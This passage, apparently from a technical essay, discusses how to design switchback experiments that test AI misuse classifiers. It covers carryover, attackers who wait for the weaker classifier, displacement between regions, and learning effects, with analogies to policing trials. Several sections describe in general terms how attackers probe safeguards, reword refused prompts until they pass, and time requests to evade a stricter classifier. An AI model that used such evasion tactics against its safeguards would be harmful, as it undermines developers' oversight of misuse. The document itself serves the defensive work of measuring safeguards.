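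Most of that error comes from the general level of misuse, so the developer can reduce the error by first subtracting the rate it expected from earlier data. Subtracting 16 from every observation changes the +38.4 to −12.8. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) similarly advises removing predictable calendar variation, because it can hide a real effect.

The exact timing of the tosses matters less than their rough frequency. Bojinov and colleagues simulated an experiment with 120 periods and m = 2. The worst-case mean squared error was 26 percent higher than under the best schedule when they tossed the coin every period, but only 4 percent higher when they tossed it every third period.

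Choosing m is harder. In another of their simulations, the true effect was 3 and m was 2. When the analysis assumed m was 1, the estimates averaged only 2. When it assumed 3, the average was right but the variance was about 50 percent higher. Overestimating m is therefore the safer mistake, but the loss of precision is serious when effects last a long time. If attackers take two weeks to adjust to a new classifier, a 12-week experiment has room for only the four tosses in the table.

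### Three ways to reduce the noise

The minimax design limits the largest possible error, but a developer may care more about the typical error. Missault and colleagues found that balanced schedules often do better on real data. Their 2025 design balances the two versions within each cluster and each period. To build these schedules, the developer can shuffle equal numbers of "new" and "old" periods for half of the clusters, then give each remaining cluster the opposite of one of those schedules.

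They tested this on two weeks of sales data from an online shop, using items as the clusters. When there was no real effect, the mean squared error was 0.003 for balanced schedules, 0.016 for independent coin tosses and 0.388 when each item kept one version throughout. When they added an immediate effect of 0.2, their tests missed it 10 percent of the time with balanced schedules, 34 percent with coin tosses and 94 percent when items never switched. A shop has thousands of items, but an AI developer may have only a handful of clusters.

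Those clusters may also differ greatly in size. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) treats this as a particular weakness of the method, because a large, volatile cluster that keeps switching between treatment and control makes the estimate unstable. Giving opposite schedules to clusters of similar size would reduce the problem, but a developer whose own API carries most of its traffic has no cluster of similar size to pair with it. The paper also reports that the standard design is still widely used in industry despite the newer refinements.

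Zeng and colleagues use results as they arrive, redrawing any assignment that leaves recent outcomes unbalanced. In their simulations, they accepted only about one draw in a hundred. With many clusters, a rule that strict would roughly halve the variance of the estimate if recent misuse rates explained half of the variation between clusters. The benefit shrinks when the treatment has a large effect, because recent rates then partly reflect which version each cluster had.

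With few clusters, this method leaves little to chance. If four clusters have recent rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the only even split pairs 10 with 40 and 20 with 30, so the only random choice is which pair gets the old classifier. The grader would also have to finish labelling each period's conversations before the next assignment. However, attackers could not use the rule to steer the experiment. The reverse of any acceptable assignment is also acceptable, so a cluster flooded with misuse would still have a one-half chance of getting the old classifier.

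In September 2026, Hu proposed replacing fixed periods with stretches of random length. At the end of each stretch, the developer always switches to the other version. In a simple form of the design, the chance of switching is low until the effects of the previous version have faded and higher afterwards. If those effects last two days, a stretch has about a 13 percent chance of ending within the first two days and then about a 35 percent chance of ending on each day after that. The average stretch lasts about four days.

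In a long experiment, this design reduces the worst-case mean squared error by at least 32 percent compared with tossing a coin every two days. The improvement comes from making very short and very long stretches between switches less common. Random timing alone doesn't explain it, since a design with a constant chance of switching did slightly worse than the coin tosses. Because the design switches everything at once, it would suit a developer that treats its whole service as one cluster.

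### Attackers who wait for the old classifier

All of these designs assume no anticipation. Suppose the misuse rate would be 20 per 100,000 conversations with the old classifier and 12 with the new one if nobody waited for the old one to return. But some attackers can tell which version is running. They could get past the new classifier with some effort, but they save their requests for a day with the old one. This moves 3 cases per 100,000 conversations from the treatment periods to the control periods, which have equal traffic.

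| | New classifier | Old classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Some attackers wait | 9 | 23 | −14 |

The average rate over the whole experiment is 16 in both rows, so the attackers' waiting prevented no misuse. But the estimated effect grew from −8 to −14, because each case that moves to a period with the old classifier lowers the new classifier's rate and raises the old one's. After a full launch, the old classifier would never return, so the attackers would stop waiting and the effect would be −8.

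The waiting attackers might instead be people the new classifier would have blocked. In that case, the rate stays at 12 in the treatment periods and rises to 23 in the control periods, for an estimate of −11. The experiment would then have caused misuse that an immediate launch would have prevented.

Shoppers do something similar when they expect a sale. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (2024) finds that when buyers wait for the lower of two prices, the usual estimate equals the true effect times a constant. In the table, that constant would be 14/8, or 1.75. Adding a third price removes the bias, though it can make the estimate noisier. A developer could try a third classifier threshold, but the correction relies on a model of how buyers respond to prices, and nobody seems to have developed an equivalent for attackers.

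Attackers could create an apparent difference between two classifiers that let through the same amount of misuse, which a bias that only multiplies the true effect can't do. If the new classifier shows more warnings, attackers may wrongly assume it blocks more and wait for the old one. If each version would otherwise have 20 cases per 100,000, moving 3 from the new version to the old would give rates of 17 and 23, an apparent effect of −6 when the true effect is zero.

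### How far random timing and secrecy help

Like Bojinov and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues defend the no-anticipation assumption by arguing that people often can't see the schedule. But an attacker who recognises today's version and expects the old one to return can wait for it without knowing the schedule.

Suppose an attacker holds back whenever the new classifier is running, regardless of which classifier runs next. Statistically, this isn't anticipation, because changing tomorrow's assignment would not change today's misuse. The estimate is still −14. Keeping the schedule secret can therefore make the no-anticipation assumption true without removing the bias it is meant to rule out.

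Random timing makes the wait for the old classifier longer. Under strict daily alternation, the old classifier is never more than a day away. With a coin toss each morning, the average wait is two days, and one time in eight it is more than three. Longer stretches between possible switches increase the wait further but leave fewer switches to learn from. A two-day delay would hardly matter to a fraud group that plans weeks ahead, but someone in the middle of breaking into a network may not be able to wait that long.

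Some of the methods that improve precision also make the schedule easier to predict. In the four-week calendar, where each weekday gets the new classifier twice and the old one twice, an attacker who knew the rule and had recorded the first three weeks could work out every assignment in the fourth. In Hu's design, a switch becomes more likely once a stretch has lasted a certain time, but its exact date remains uncertain. With independent coin tosses, past assignments don't help predict the next one. If organised attackers are the main concern, it seems worth accepting some imbalance to keep the schedule unpredictable, and correcting for known weekly cycles in the analysis.

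The developer can also try to hide which version is running by giving both classifiers the same block messages and response times. But attackers can still find that a request fails on one day and succeeds on another. They may never notice this pattern if the two versions disagree about few requests, so attackers waiting for the more lenient version are a greater threat to tests of large changes.

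### A test for anticipation

Liu and Zhong developed a test for cases in which people know or can guess the next assignment. Their example is a rider who declines a fare of $2.20 a mile because the company has announced a fare of $2 for the next period. If future assignments have no effect, outcomes just before a change should not depend on which version comes next.

Before a classifier experiment, the developer would choose a date and hold the schedule fixed up to that point. The developer would then redraw the later coin tosses many times and compare each redrawn schedule with the real one, using only outcomes from before the two first differ. This would test whether misuse is related to the later schedule, as it might be if attackers had obtained the calendar. For example, misuse on days with the new classifier might then average 9 before a switch to the old one and 12 before another day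 with the new one.

In simulations with 28 to 148 independently assigned blocks, the test kept false alarms under control and detected anticipation more often as its effect grew. The test may have little power when misuse is rare. When fair coin tosses set the schedule, half of the redrawn schedules differ from the real one at the first new toss, so half of the comparisons depend mainly on the outcome in the single period before that toss. The proof that the test is valid assumes independent tosses, so it doesn't directly cover schedules that are balanced, respond to earlier results or have stretches of random length.

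The test also can't detect attackers who wait without knowing the schedule. Their misuse rate on days with the new classifier is 9 whether or not the old version is used the next day, so there is no relationship to find. A developer would be making a serious mistake by trusting the −14 because of a negative result.

The number of misuse attempts can also help show whether people are waiting for the old classifier to return. If they are, attempts under the old classifier should rise above the level from before the experiment. If the new classifier only discourages people, attempts should fall while it is running and stay at their usual level under the old one. An unrelated increase in misuse could also raise attempts under the old classifier, so the developer needs several weeks of earlier data to know how much the level normally varies.

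## Carryover from one period to the next

A classifier can keep affecting misuse after the developer switches it off, for example because its account bans still apply when the old version returns. The fourth premise, that there is no carryover, is therefore almost certainly false for safety classifiers. An experiment can still work if the carryover fades fast enough for the developer to discard the affected observations. Some carryover probably fades that fast, but the effects of what attackers learn about a classifier probably last too long.

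### How carryover fades

Two assumptions about carryover are common. The simpler one, which the minimax design relies on, is that carryover lasts at most m periods. With daily periods and m = 2, Monday's classifier can affect misuse on Tuesday and Wednesday but not on Thursday. Suspensions that always last exactly a week would fit this assumption with m = 7.

The other assumption is that carryover decays geometrically, meaning a fixed fraction of it disappears each period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) assumes that the influence of an assignment shrinks at least as fast as exp(−k/t) after k periods, where t is the mixing time. With a mixing time of 1.44 days, the influence halves every day. A classifier that lowers misuse by 6 on the day it runs might then lower it by 3 the next day, 1.5 the day after, and so on. Running it permanently would eventually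 lower misuse by 12 a day. Geometric decay never quite reaches zero, but in this example more than 11.9 of the 12 comes from the first seven days. The assumption would suit a case where discouraged users come back a few at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose the misuse rate under the old classifier is 20 per 100,000 conversations. The new classifier lowers it by 8 on the day it runs and by a further 4 the next day, whichever version is running then. Each day's rate therefore depends on which classifier was assigned that day and which was assigned the day before.

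| Yesterday | Today | Today's misuse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 20 |
| Old | New | 12 |
| New | New | 8 |
| New | Old | 16 |

The global average treatment effect compares using the new classifier every day with using the old one every day, so it is 8 − 20 = −12. If the developer alternates daily, every day with the new classifier follows a day with the old one and has a rate of 12. Every day with the old classifier follows a day with the new one and has a rate of 16. The estimate is therefore 12 − 16 = −4, a third of the true effect.

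Adding a second cluster on the opposite schedule doesn't help, because it produces the same 12s and 16s, and two-way fixed effects also gives −4. Choosing the classifier by coin toss each day is better, because half of the days with each version then follow a day with the same version. The rates average 10 with the new classifier and 18 with the old one, so the estimate is −8, which is the immediate effect without the delayed one.

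To recover the full effect, the developer can use longer periods. With three-day periods, the rates are as follows.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Old classifier | 16 | 20 | 20 |

Using all three days of each period gives an estimate of about −9.3. Dropping the first day as a burn-in gives exactly −12. Without a burn-in, the estimate for periods of L days is −12 + 8/L, so even two-week periods would leave a small error. The burn-in removes this error but discards a third of the data. A four-week experiment also fits only nine three-day periods, compared with 28 one-day periods.

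The developer could also keep daily periods and add yesterday's assignment to the regression as a second variable, an approach that Hu and Wager trace to the 1941 dairy trials. If a coin toss decides each day's version, the regression can separately estimate the immediate effect of −8 and the delayed effect of −4, which sum to −12. Under strict alternation it can't separate them, because yesterday's assignment is always the opposite of today's. The regression also needs to include enough earlier days. If the carryover lasts a week, including only yesterday will miss most of it.

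### Estimates with the wrong sign

The estimate can even have the wrong sign if the delayed effect is larger than the immediate one. Suppose the new classifier lowers misuse by 4 on the same day and by 8 on the next, because the enforcement team takes a day to review flags and ban accounts. The true effect is still −12. But if the two classifiers alternate daily, the rate is 16 on days with the new classifier and 12 on days with the old one, so the new classifier seems to have raised misuse by 4.

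Pankratev produced this kind of reversal in simulations published in June 2026. The simulated treatment raised the outcome by 20 if left on permanently, but switching it on and off created carryover that lasted three hours. At the strongest setting, the model's formula implies that an hour of treatment changed the outcome by −16 immediately and by +18, +12 and +6 over the next three hours. Because each hour's assignment was random, comparing treated and untreated hours mostly measured the immediate effect. The estimates, which also contained sampling error, averaged between −18 and −20.

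More precise methods were more likely to give a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. A plain comparison did so in 11 percent of the simulated experiments. The most precise method, which also used a machine-learning prediction of each outcome, did so in 38 percent, because it put a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong number. Pankratev suggests that a large disagreement between adjusted and unadjusted estimates could be an early warning of interference. That warning would have been little use in these simulations, since all the methods were wrong by about the same amount.

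Pankratev chose the strength of the carryover to make the reversal easy to see, so the simulations don't show how often it happens. As evidence that reversals do happen, Pankratev cites Xiong, Chin and Taylor's analysis of ride-hailing experiments, in which 68 percent of 890 estimated effect curves changed sign as the treatment lasted longer. Some of those changes may be noise, because an estimate of a small effect can easily cross zero by chance. Still, if a stricter classifier appears to raise misuse, the developer should check for delayed bans before concluding that the classifier is worse.

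### Choosing the length of a period

Hu and Wager worked out how long periods should be when carryover decays geometrically. Let T be the total length of the experiment and l the length of each period. Without a burn-in, the bias from carryover is proportional to 1/l, as in the worked example. The chance error is proportional to √(l/T), because there are T/l separate assignments. Longer periods therefore reduce the bias but increase the chance error. The two shrink at the same rate as T grows if l is proportional to T^(1/3), and the total error is then proportional to T^(−1/3). Without carryover it would be proportional to T^(−1/2). With carryover, halving the error therefore takes an experiment eight times as long, instead of four times.

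A burn-in can restore most of the lost precision. The remaining carryover shrinks exponentially as the developer drops more observations after each switch, so both the burn-in and the periods can stay fairly short even in a long experiment. The error then falls almost as fast as T^(−1/2). In one set of simulations, as the experiment grew from 400 time steps to 6,400, the best period length grew from about 60 steps to 480 without a burn-in, but only from about 40 to 70 with one.

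Hu and Wager also simulated a ride-sharing company testing a rule for dispatching drivers. Each experiment had 100 periods of 4,000 seconds. Dropping the first 800 seconds of each period cut the bias in the estimated effect on profit from 2.64 to 0.56 and the mean squared error from 13.65 to 7.46. The share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true effect rose from 78 to 92 percent. Dropping 1,600 seconds reduced the bias further, to 0.16, but raised the mean squared error to 8.26 because fewer observations remained. In a simpler simulation where carryover faded slowly, none of the intervals calculated without dropping the start of each period contained the true effect.

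### When a burn-in does not help

An analysis with a burn-in measures the effect only at the times it keeps. Suppose a developer switches at midnight and drops the first six hours of each day. A fraud group works during those hours, so the new classifier lowers the misuse rate by 20 during them and by 4 during the rest of the day. If traffic is even, the average effect is (6 × −20 + 18 × −4) / 24 = −8. The developer will estimate −4, however long the experiment runs, because it discards the fraud group's hours every day.

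Hu and Wager show that this error can be as large as the largest difference between effects at any two times, multiplied by the share of each period that the burn-in removes. Here that is 16 × 6/24 = 4. When the effects inside and outside the burn-in may differ this much, no choice of burn-in guarantees that the error shrinks faster than T^(−1/3). As T grows, long periods without a burn-in do as well as any other choice.

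They also propose a correction for experiments that choose each period's version with a coin toss. Half the time the toss repeats the previous version, so there is no new carryover. The analyst can keep the early hours of those periods and give them about double weight, to make up for the early hours that the burn-in removes after real switches. In the fraud example, this brings the fraud group's hours back into the estimate. In the ride-sharing simulation, the correction with an 800-second burn-in had a bias of 0.40 and a mean squared error of 7.66, about the same as the ordinary burn-in. A developer could also vary the hour of the switch so that the burn-in doesn't always remove the same part of the day.

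Hu and Wager suggest choosing a burn-in by lengthening it step by step until the estimate stops changing. The developer should do this with data from an earlier experiment, because using the same data to choose the burn-in and estimate the effect can make the confidence interval misleading.

Liu and Zhong offer a formal test of how long carryover lasts. The test first checks whether assignments before yesterday affect today's outcome, then whether assignments before the day before yesterday do, and so on, stopping at the first length it cannot reject. That length is a lower bound. If the test rejects lengths of one, two and three days but not four, the carryover lasts at least four days, but it could last for months. Misuse is rare enough that the test could easily stop too early. The test also assumes that future assignments don't affect today's outcome, which could be false if attackers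 wait for weaker periods.

### The case for switching often

Besides reducing the number of assignments, long periods make it harder to separate the classifiers' effects from other changes in misuse. Suppose a fraud campaign adds 10 to the misuse rate for four days. If the developer alternates classifiers daily, each gets two of those days and the campaign cancels out of the comparison. With four-day periods, the whole campaign may fall on one classifier.

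*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (Wen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) analyses this trade-off. The error in each interval is the unexplained part of the outcome, written e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. If one version runs all day, the uncertainty in the estimate depends on the variance of e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ and so on. If the version changes every interval, it depends on the variance of e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄ and so on. When high errors tend to follow high errors, they add up in the first case and largely cancel in the second.

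They conclude that frequent switching is best when carryover is weak and neighbouring errors are positively correlated. Most of the errors were positively correlated in two datasets from a ride-sharing company. Changing versions once a day is better if most of the errors are negatively correlated, and switching rarely is better if carryover is large.

In misuse data, errors are probably positively correlated, because campaigns last for days, and carryover is probably large. Carryover seems the more important problem. A developer can reduce noise by adding clusters or running the experiment for longer, and can use period constants to remove slow changes that all clusters share, but none of these removes carryover bias.

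Two of Wen and colleagues' assumptions also fit attackers poorly. The first is that each day starts fresh, which is reasonable for ride-sharing because few people order rides between 1 and 5 in the morning, but attackers remember what worked the day before. The second is that the experimenter can observe the state of the market, such as the number of free drivers, and adjust for it. For misuse, that state would include what attackers know and how many spare accounts they have, which the developer can't observe. Hu and Wager's methods don't require observing the state, but they work only if its effects fade.

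### How one day's classifier changes the next day's misuse

Some kinds of carryover make the old classifier's periods resemble the new one's, so the experiment understates the reduction in misuse, while other kinds exaggerate the difference.

Bans usually cause the experiment to understate the new classifier's effect, because accounts banned while it is running are also missing from the next period with the old classifier. The experiment can instead overstate the effect if the developer mainly bans people whom it later finds to have obtained prohibited help. More of them succeed under the old classifier, so its periods lead to more bans, which reduce misuse in the following periods and make the new classifier look more effective than it is. A burn-in helps only if it is longer than the time an operator takes to replace an account. Organised networks may need hours, while someone with a single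 account may never return.

The experiment also understates the new classifier's benefit when blocked users give up. Suppose 5 of the old classifier's 20 cases per 100,000 come from dabblers who leave the first time the new classifier blocks them. After the first few days, they are missing under both versions, so the old classifier's rate falls to 15 and the measured benefit in later periods excludes those 5 cases. If the dabblers return after a week, longer periods will capture most of the effect. If they never return, the developer can detect their departure only by comparing the experiment with the weeks before it.

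Postponed requests exaggerate the measured reduction in misuse, just as deliberately waiting for the old classifier does. Someone blocked by the new classifier on Monday may try again on Tuesday and succeed because the old one is running. If most people retry within a day, dropping the first day of each period removes most of the problem.

Conversations that span a switch mix the two versions. An attacker may spend an hour under the old classifier leading a model towards a prohibited answer and receive it just after the new one takes over. The failure then counts against the new classifier, even if that classifier would have stopped the conversation earlier. In the opposite direction, the new classifier may end a conversation that would have succeeded after the switch back. Both errors shrink the estimated reduction in misuse. The developer can avoid them by keeping each conversation on the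 version it started with and counting the result in the period when it started. Conversations would need a time limit, because otherwise an attacker could keep one open under the old classifier for days. Deleting the conversations that span a switch would be worse, since elaborate operations are more likely to span one than quick questions are.

Information that attackers already have usually makes the new classifier look better than it is. A person who gets a working phishing kit from the model on Monday, under the old classifier, has no reason to ask for one on Tuesday. The misuse rate under the new classifier is then lower because some attackers got what they wanted under the old one. But a partial answer can also make the next request easier. An attacker who got most of a program on Monday may need only a few harmless-looking corrections on Tuesday, which the new classifier lets through,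 so the experiment would understate the reduction in misuse. A burn-in can't fix either problem if the person keeps the information and never needs to ask for it again.

### Knowledge that does not fade

Attackers who learn from refusals are the hardest case. When one wording is refused, they can keep changing it until it works. In the following example, the old classifier has a steady misuse rate of 20 because attackers already know it well. The new classifier's misuse rate starts at 8 and rises by 1 with each further day the classifier runs, until it levels off at 18.

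In a four-week experiment, the new classifier runs for 14 days. Its rate over those days averages about 14.1, so the estimated effect is −5.9. If it had run for all 28 days, attackers would have had twice as long to learn and its rate would have averaged 16, so the global average treatment effect for those four weeks is −4. Over a whole year, that effect would be close to −2.

The schedule doesn't affect the estimate of −5.9, because 14 days with the new classifier give the same average in any order. Using week-long periods and dropping the first day of each as a burn-in would only change the estimate slightly, to −5.5. Burn-ins work when the effects of earlier assignments fade over time. Hu and Wager say their assumption rules out effects that accumulate or persist, so their results on burn-ins don't apply to this kind of learning.

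Attackers' learning will usually make the new classifier look better in the experiment than it will be in the long run. It exaggerates the benefit more if a wording that gets past the new classifier also works better against the old one, because that raises the rate of misuse under the old one. Learning could have the opposite effect if attackers practise during the old classifier's periods, as they might on the more weakly protected account in an A/B test.

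The new classifier may also have no single effect to estimate. In the example, the reduction is 12 on the first day and 2 from the eleventh day on, so any average depends on how many days the developer includes. In reality the rate might never level off, since attackers share techniques and developers retrain classifiers in response. A series of estimates by the number of days the new classifier has already run would be more useful. The estimated effect would shrink over time if learning raised the new classifier's rate, but also if discouraged users lowered the old classifier's rate. With few cases per week and a trend in misuse, the developer may not be able to tell which rate has moved.

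The hours that paid testers reported to Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of how long it takes to learn to get around a classifier. Against Anthropic's older classifiers, testers found four techniques that drew substantial answers to all eight test questions about weapons, spending an average of 27 hours per technique. They found only one such technique against the redesigned classifier, and it took 100 hours. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a technique that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the questions.

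For someone working full time, 27 hours is less than a week and 100 hours is two and a half weeks. Real attackers may be quicker, because they often need an answer to one question instead of eight, or slower, because they have less skill or time. Either way, attackers could be learning throughout a four-week experiment, and dropping the first few hours of data after each switch would not remove the carryover.

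### What a block tells an attacker

How quickly attackers learn depends partly on what the developer shows them. In June 2026, Anthropic decided to make some hidden safeguards visible. A visible safeguard lets honest users understand why they got no answer or a weaker one, but it also helps attackers learn faster. With a hidden safeguard, an attacker may have to test the answer to find out whether it is any good, which could take days if the answer is a long program.

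In September 2026, after coordinated attacks, Anthropic decided to charge for some blocked requests. This is indirect evidence that attackers probe its safeguards on a large scale, because charging for failed attempts mostly affects people who make many of them. It is consistent with the case of the lab that tried over 12,000 requests to find a few that revealed Claude's hidden reasoning. The decision to charge doesn't show how much attackers learned from the blocks, or whether they could have detected a change from one classifier to another.

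Charging for blocked requests can also cause carryover. If the new classifier blocks twice as many requests, an attacker who keeps trying pays about twice as much on the days it runs and may have less to spend the next day. The misuse rate under the old classifier would then fall, and the experiment would understate how much the new one reduces misuse. Attackers who use stolen keys wouldn't be affected, since someone else pays. The developer should keep charges and block messages the same throughout the experiment. A more informative message introduced halfway through would mainly speed up attackers' learning about the new classifier, so period constants would not remove the message's effect.

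### Police officers with and without cameras

A police experiment had the same problem of learned behaviour. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, studied whether cameras reduced the use of force and citizen complaints in Rialto, California. For a year, they randomly chose the shifts on which officers would wear cameras. The same officers worked both kinds of shift, so the design was essentially a switchback with shifts as its periods.

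The website Crime in America reports that officers used force 25 times during the study, 17 times on shifts without cameras and 8 times on shifts with them. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that summarises evaluations, describes the difference in force as statistically significant but reports no significant difference in complaints. The evidence on force is weaker than that description suggests, because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur about 11 percent of the time if cameras had no effect and the two kinds of shift were equally common. Complaints fell by 90 percent compared with the period before the trial, from 0.7 to 0.07 per 1,000 contacts with the public.

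Critics objected that the two conditions contaminated each other. An officer who gets used to behaving well on camera may keep doing so on shifts without a camera. A later trial in Washington, DC, assigned cameras to individual officers instead, which the researchers said avoided several problems in earlier designs. They gave cameras to 1,189 officers and none to another 1,035, and found no significant effects.

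Ariel, Sutherland and Sherman (2018) defended the Rialto experiment in *Preventing treatment spillover contamination in criminological field experiments*. They conceded that officers could carry changes in behaviour into shifts without cameras, and called the random assignment of shifts the "least worst option". They thought the Washington design was more seriously contaminated, because officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them. They cited the Washington report's own figure that a colleague with a camera was present on 70 percent of the calls that officers without one attended. They also argued that carryover makes shifts without cameras more like shifts with them, so the measured difference is a lower bound on the true effect.

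The criticism of the Washington trial is persuasive, and it applies equally to an A/B test in which one person controls accounts with both classifiers. The lower-bound argument is weaker because it depends on the direction of the carryover. An officer who holds back while wearing a camera might be rougher on the next shift without one. The difference between shifts would then exaggerate the camera's effect, much as postponed requests exaggerate a classifier's. Ariel and his co-authors had reasons to expect good habits to persist, but the comparison between shifts can't confirm that they did.

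A larger study shows how completely carryover might hide an effect. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Contagious Accountability*, used the Rialto design with 1,847 officers at seven sites, apparently including Rialto itself. Citizens filed 1,539 complaints in the year before the trials. During the trials, complaints fell 93 percent, to an annual rate of 113. Yet 27 complaints were about shifts with cameras and 30 were about shifts without them, not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that officers had learned to behave as if someone were watching, even when their cameras were off.

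If they are right, the randomised comparison missed almost the entire effect. But the study did not include any police departments that went without cameras during the same months. Complaints on both kinds of shift could also have fallen because departments changed how they recorded complaints, or because officers knew researchers were studying them. The results are consistent both with cameras having a large effect that carried over completely and with cameras having no effect. A developer whose switchback found no difference between two classifiers would face the same ambiguity.

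A developer would also have less reason than the Rialto researchers to call its estimate a lower bound. The researchers believed that police officers learned to do what the cameras were meant to encourage, which made the two conditions more alike. Attackers instead learn to defeat the classifier, and this learning, along with postponed requests and information they already have, can make the measured reduction larger than the lasting one. Bans and discouragement make it smaller. Unless the developer can show which effects outweigh the others, it can't say whether the true reduction is larger or smaller than its estimate.

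## Interference between clusters that run at the same time

The sixth premise is that one cluster's classifier doesn't affect misuse in the other clusters. This is probably false for any service that attackers can reach through more than one cluster. Blocked attackers can move to a cluster that still has the old classifier, and they can tell each other what works. The two classifiers may also learn from each other's traffic, or compete for the same computers and staff. Some of these effects exaggerate the new classifier's benefit and others hide it.

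### Misuse that moves to a control cluster

Suppose two regions have equal traffic and each has a misuse rate of 20 per 100,000 conversations under the old classifier. One region gets the new classifier, which prevents 8 cases per 100,000 conversations. But the people behind 2 of those 8 cases send their requests through the other region and succeed.

| | Region with the new classifier | Region with the old classifier | Difference |
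|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Some attackers move | 12 | 22 | −10 |

After a full launch, misusers would have no region with a weaker classifier to move to, so the rate would be 12 in both regions and the effect would be −8. The experiment exaggerates the effect by a quarter. Switching the regions back and forth doesn't help, because the displaced misuse moves to whichever region has the old classifier that day.

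Even the −8 is correct only if the people who moved had no other way to succeed. If they moved only because it was easier, and would otherwise have worked out how to get past the new classifier, the rate after a full launch would be 14 and the true effect would be −6. The experiment's estimate is −10 in both cases.

Research on policing suggests that displacement is often smaller than people expect. Many police forces concentrate patrols on hot spots, a few places with a lot of crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) cites a review by Johnson, Guerette and Bowers, who found that the benefits spread to nearby areas at least as often as the crime did. It also cites a study of Dallas, where violent crime in the targeted hot spots fell by an average of 11 percent in the first year with no sign of displacement.

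Whether crime is displaced to untreated streets may depend on the type of crime. In 2016, an experiment in Bogotá treated 756 of the city's 136,984 street segments. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reports that the original analysis found no significant displacement of violent crime but marginally significant displacement of property crime. It also warns that ordinary significance tests can mislead when treating one street may affect many others. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that people plan thefts more than they plan assaults. Organised misuse of AI is also planned, so it may be displaced in the same way as property crime.

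A finding of no displacement is also uninformative if the patrols prevented no crime. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) reanalyses a hot-spot experiment and concludes that large displacement within a kilometre is unlikely. But it finds no clear reduction in crime at the hot spots, so there may have been no prevented crime to displace.

Moving is also much easier online than it is for a burglar, who has to travel to a new street and get to know it. Someone with accounts in two regions only has to choose between them, and some attackers could automate the choice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A group with that kind of software could probably also check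 which region blocks fewer of its requests.

Benefits could spread with classifiers too, because attackers who don't know where the new classifier is running may give up in both regions. If this lowered the rate in the control region from 20 to 18, the difference would shrink to −6, and the experiment would understate the benefit. Pankratev simulated a similar spillover, in which part of the treatment's effect reached control clusters from their two nearest neighbours. At the strongest setting, all of the analysis methods used estimated a true effect of 20 as about 12.

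### What Anthropic's September report shows about displacement

The September report, which covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, seems at first to show large-scale displacement. In the cyber cases, attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Across all seven kinds of harm, the only case involving Fable or Mythos was illicit distillation. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce both models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

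Displacement would produce this pattern. Attackers would try the strongest model, find that its safeguards blocked them, and settle for a weaker model with weaker safeguards. Zhipu's staff did something like this when they left Fable 5 for models whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

The pattern also has simpler explanations. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*), so attackers could have used it for less than three of the nine months. Some operations were probably already running before then, with software their operators had built around older models. Those models were evidently good enough, since several attackers used them to break into many organisations.

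The safeguards may also have stopped people who then gave up. Those people would leave no cases on Fable and add none on Opus, so total misuse would fall. To distinguish this from displacement, Anthropic would need to know whether misuse on Opus was higher than it would have been without Fable's safeguards, and the report doesn't include that comparison.

Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and new, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can show that attackers used Opus, but not what share of all misuse took place there, so the report is weak evidence of displacement in general. Better evidence would come from operators whose accounts Anthropic had already linked. If their attempts on Opus rose just after Fable blocked them, while attempts by similar operators who had never tried Fable did not, displacement would be the likely cause.

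### Techniques that spread between attackers

Attackers can also affect another cluster without moving to it, by sharing what they have learned. Suppose someone in the region with the new classifier finds a wording that gets past it and posts it on a forum. The wording also works against the old classifier, so misuse per 100,000 rises by 3 in both regions, from 12 to 15 under the new classifier and from 20 to 23 under the old one. The difference between the regions is still −8. But if everyone had kept the old classifier, nobody would have needed the new wording and the rate would have stayed at 20, so the true effect of switching everywhere is 15 − 20 = −5.

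Two-way fixed effects can't correct this error and help to hide it. The rise is the same in both regions, so the period constants remove it as they would remove the effect of a police operation. The regression can't distinguish a shared rise caused by the new classifier from one with another cause.

As in an A/B test, the error has the opposite sign if attackers practise on the old classifier. If that practice raises the new classifier's rate from 12 to 15, the experiment measures a change of −5, but a full launch would produce a change of −8.

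The September report gives some evidence of how quickly methods spread. In November 2025, Anthropic described attacks by one suspected state-sponsored group that AI had carried out largely on its own. Ten months later, it reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was working this way, and that free software reproduces much of the method. A wording that defeats a classifier may spread differently from these methods of attacking computer networks. A forum post can reach thousands of people in a day, but an attacker may prefer to keep the wording secret so that the developer doesn't fix the weakness.

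### Classifiers that learn from each other's traffic

Developers retrain classifiers on recent conversations. Anthropic, for example, says it used what it learned from each case in the September report to strengthen its safeguards. If a developer keeps retraining during an experiment and pools the conversations from all clusters, each classifier will learn partly from traffic that the other handled.

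Suppose the new classifier flags a type of scam that the old one misses, so its traffic provides better training examples. Training any classifier only on this traffic lowers the misuse rate by 4 per 100,000. If half of the training data comes from this traffic, the rate falls by 2 per 100,000.

| | New classifier | Old classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier everywhere | 12 | 20 | −8 |
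| Half the clusters each, with pooled training data | 14 | 18 | −4 |

The experiment shows half of the true effect, because the old classifier improves by learning from examples it would never have found, and the new one improves less than it would in a full launch.

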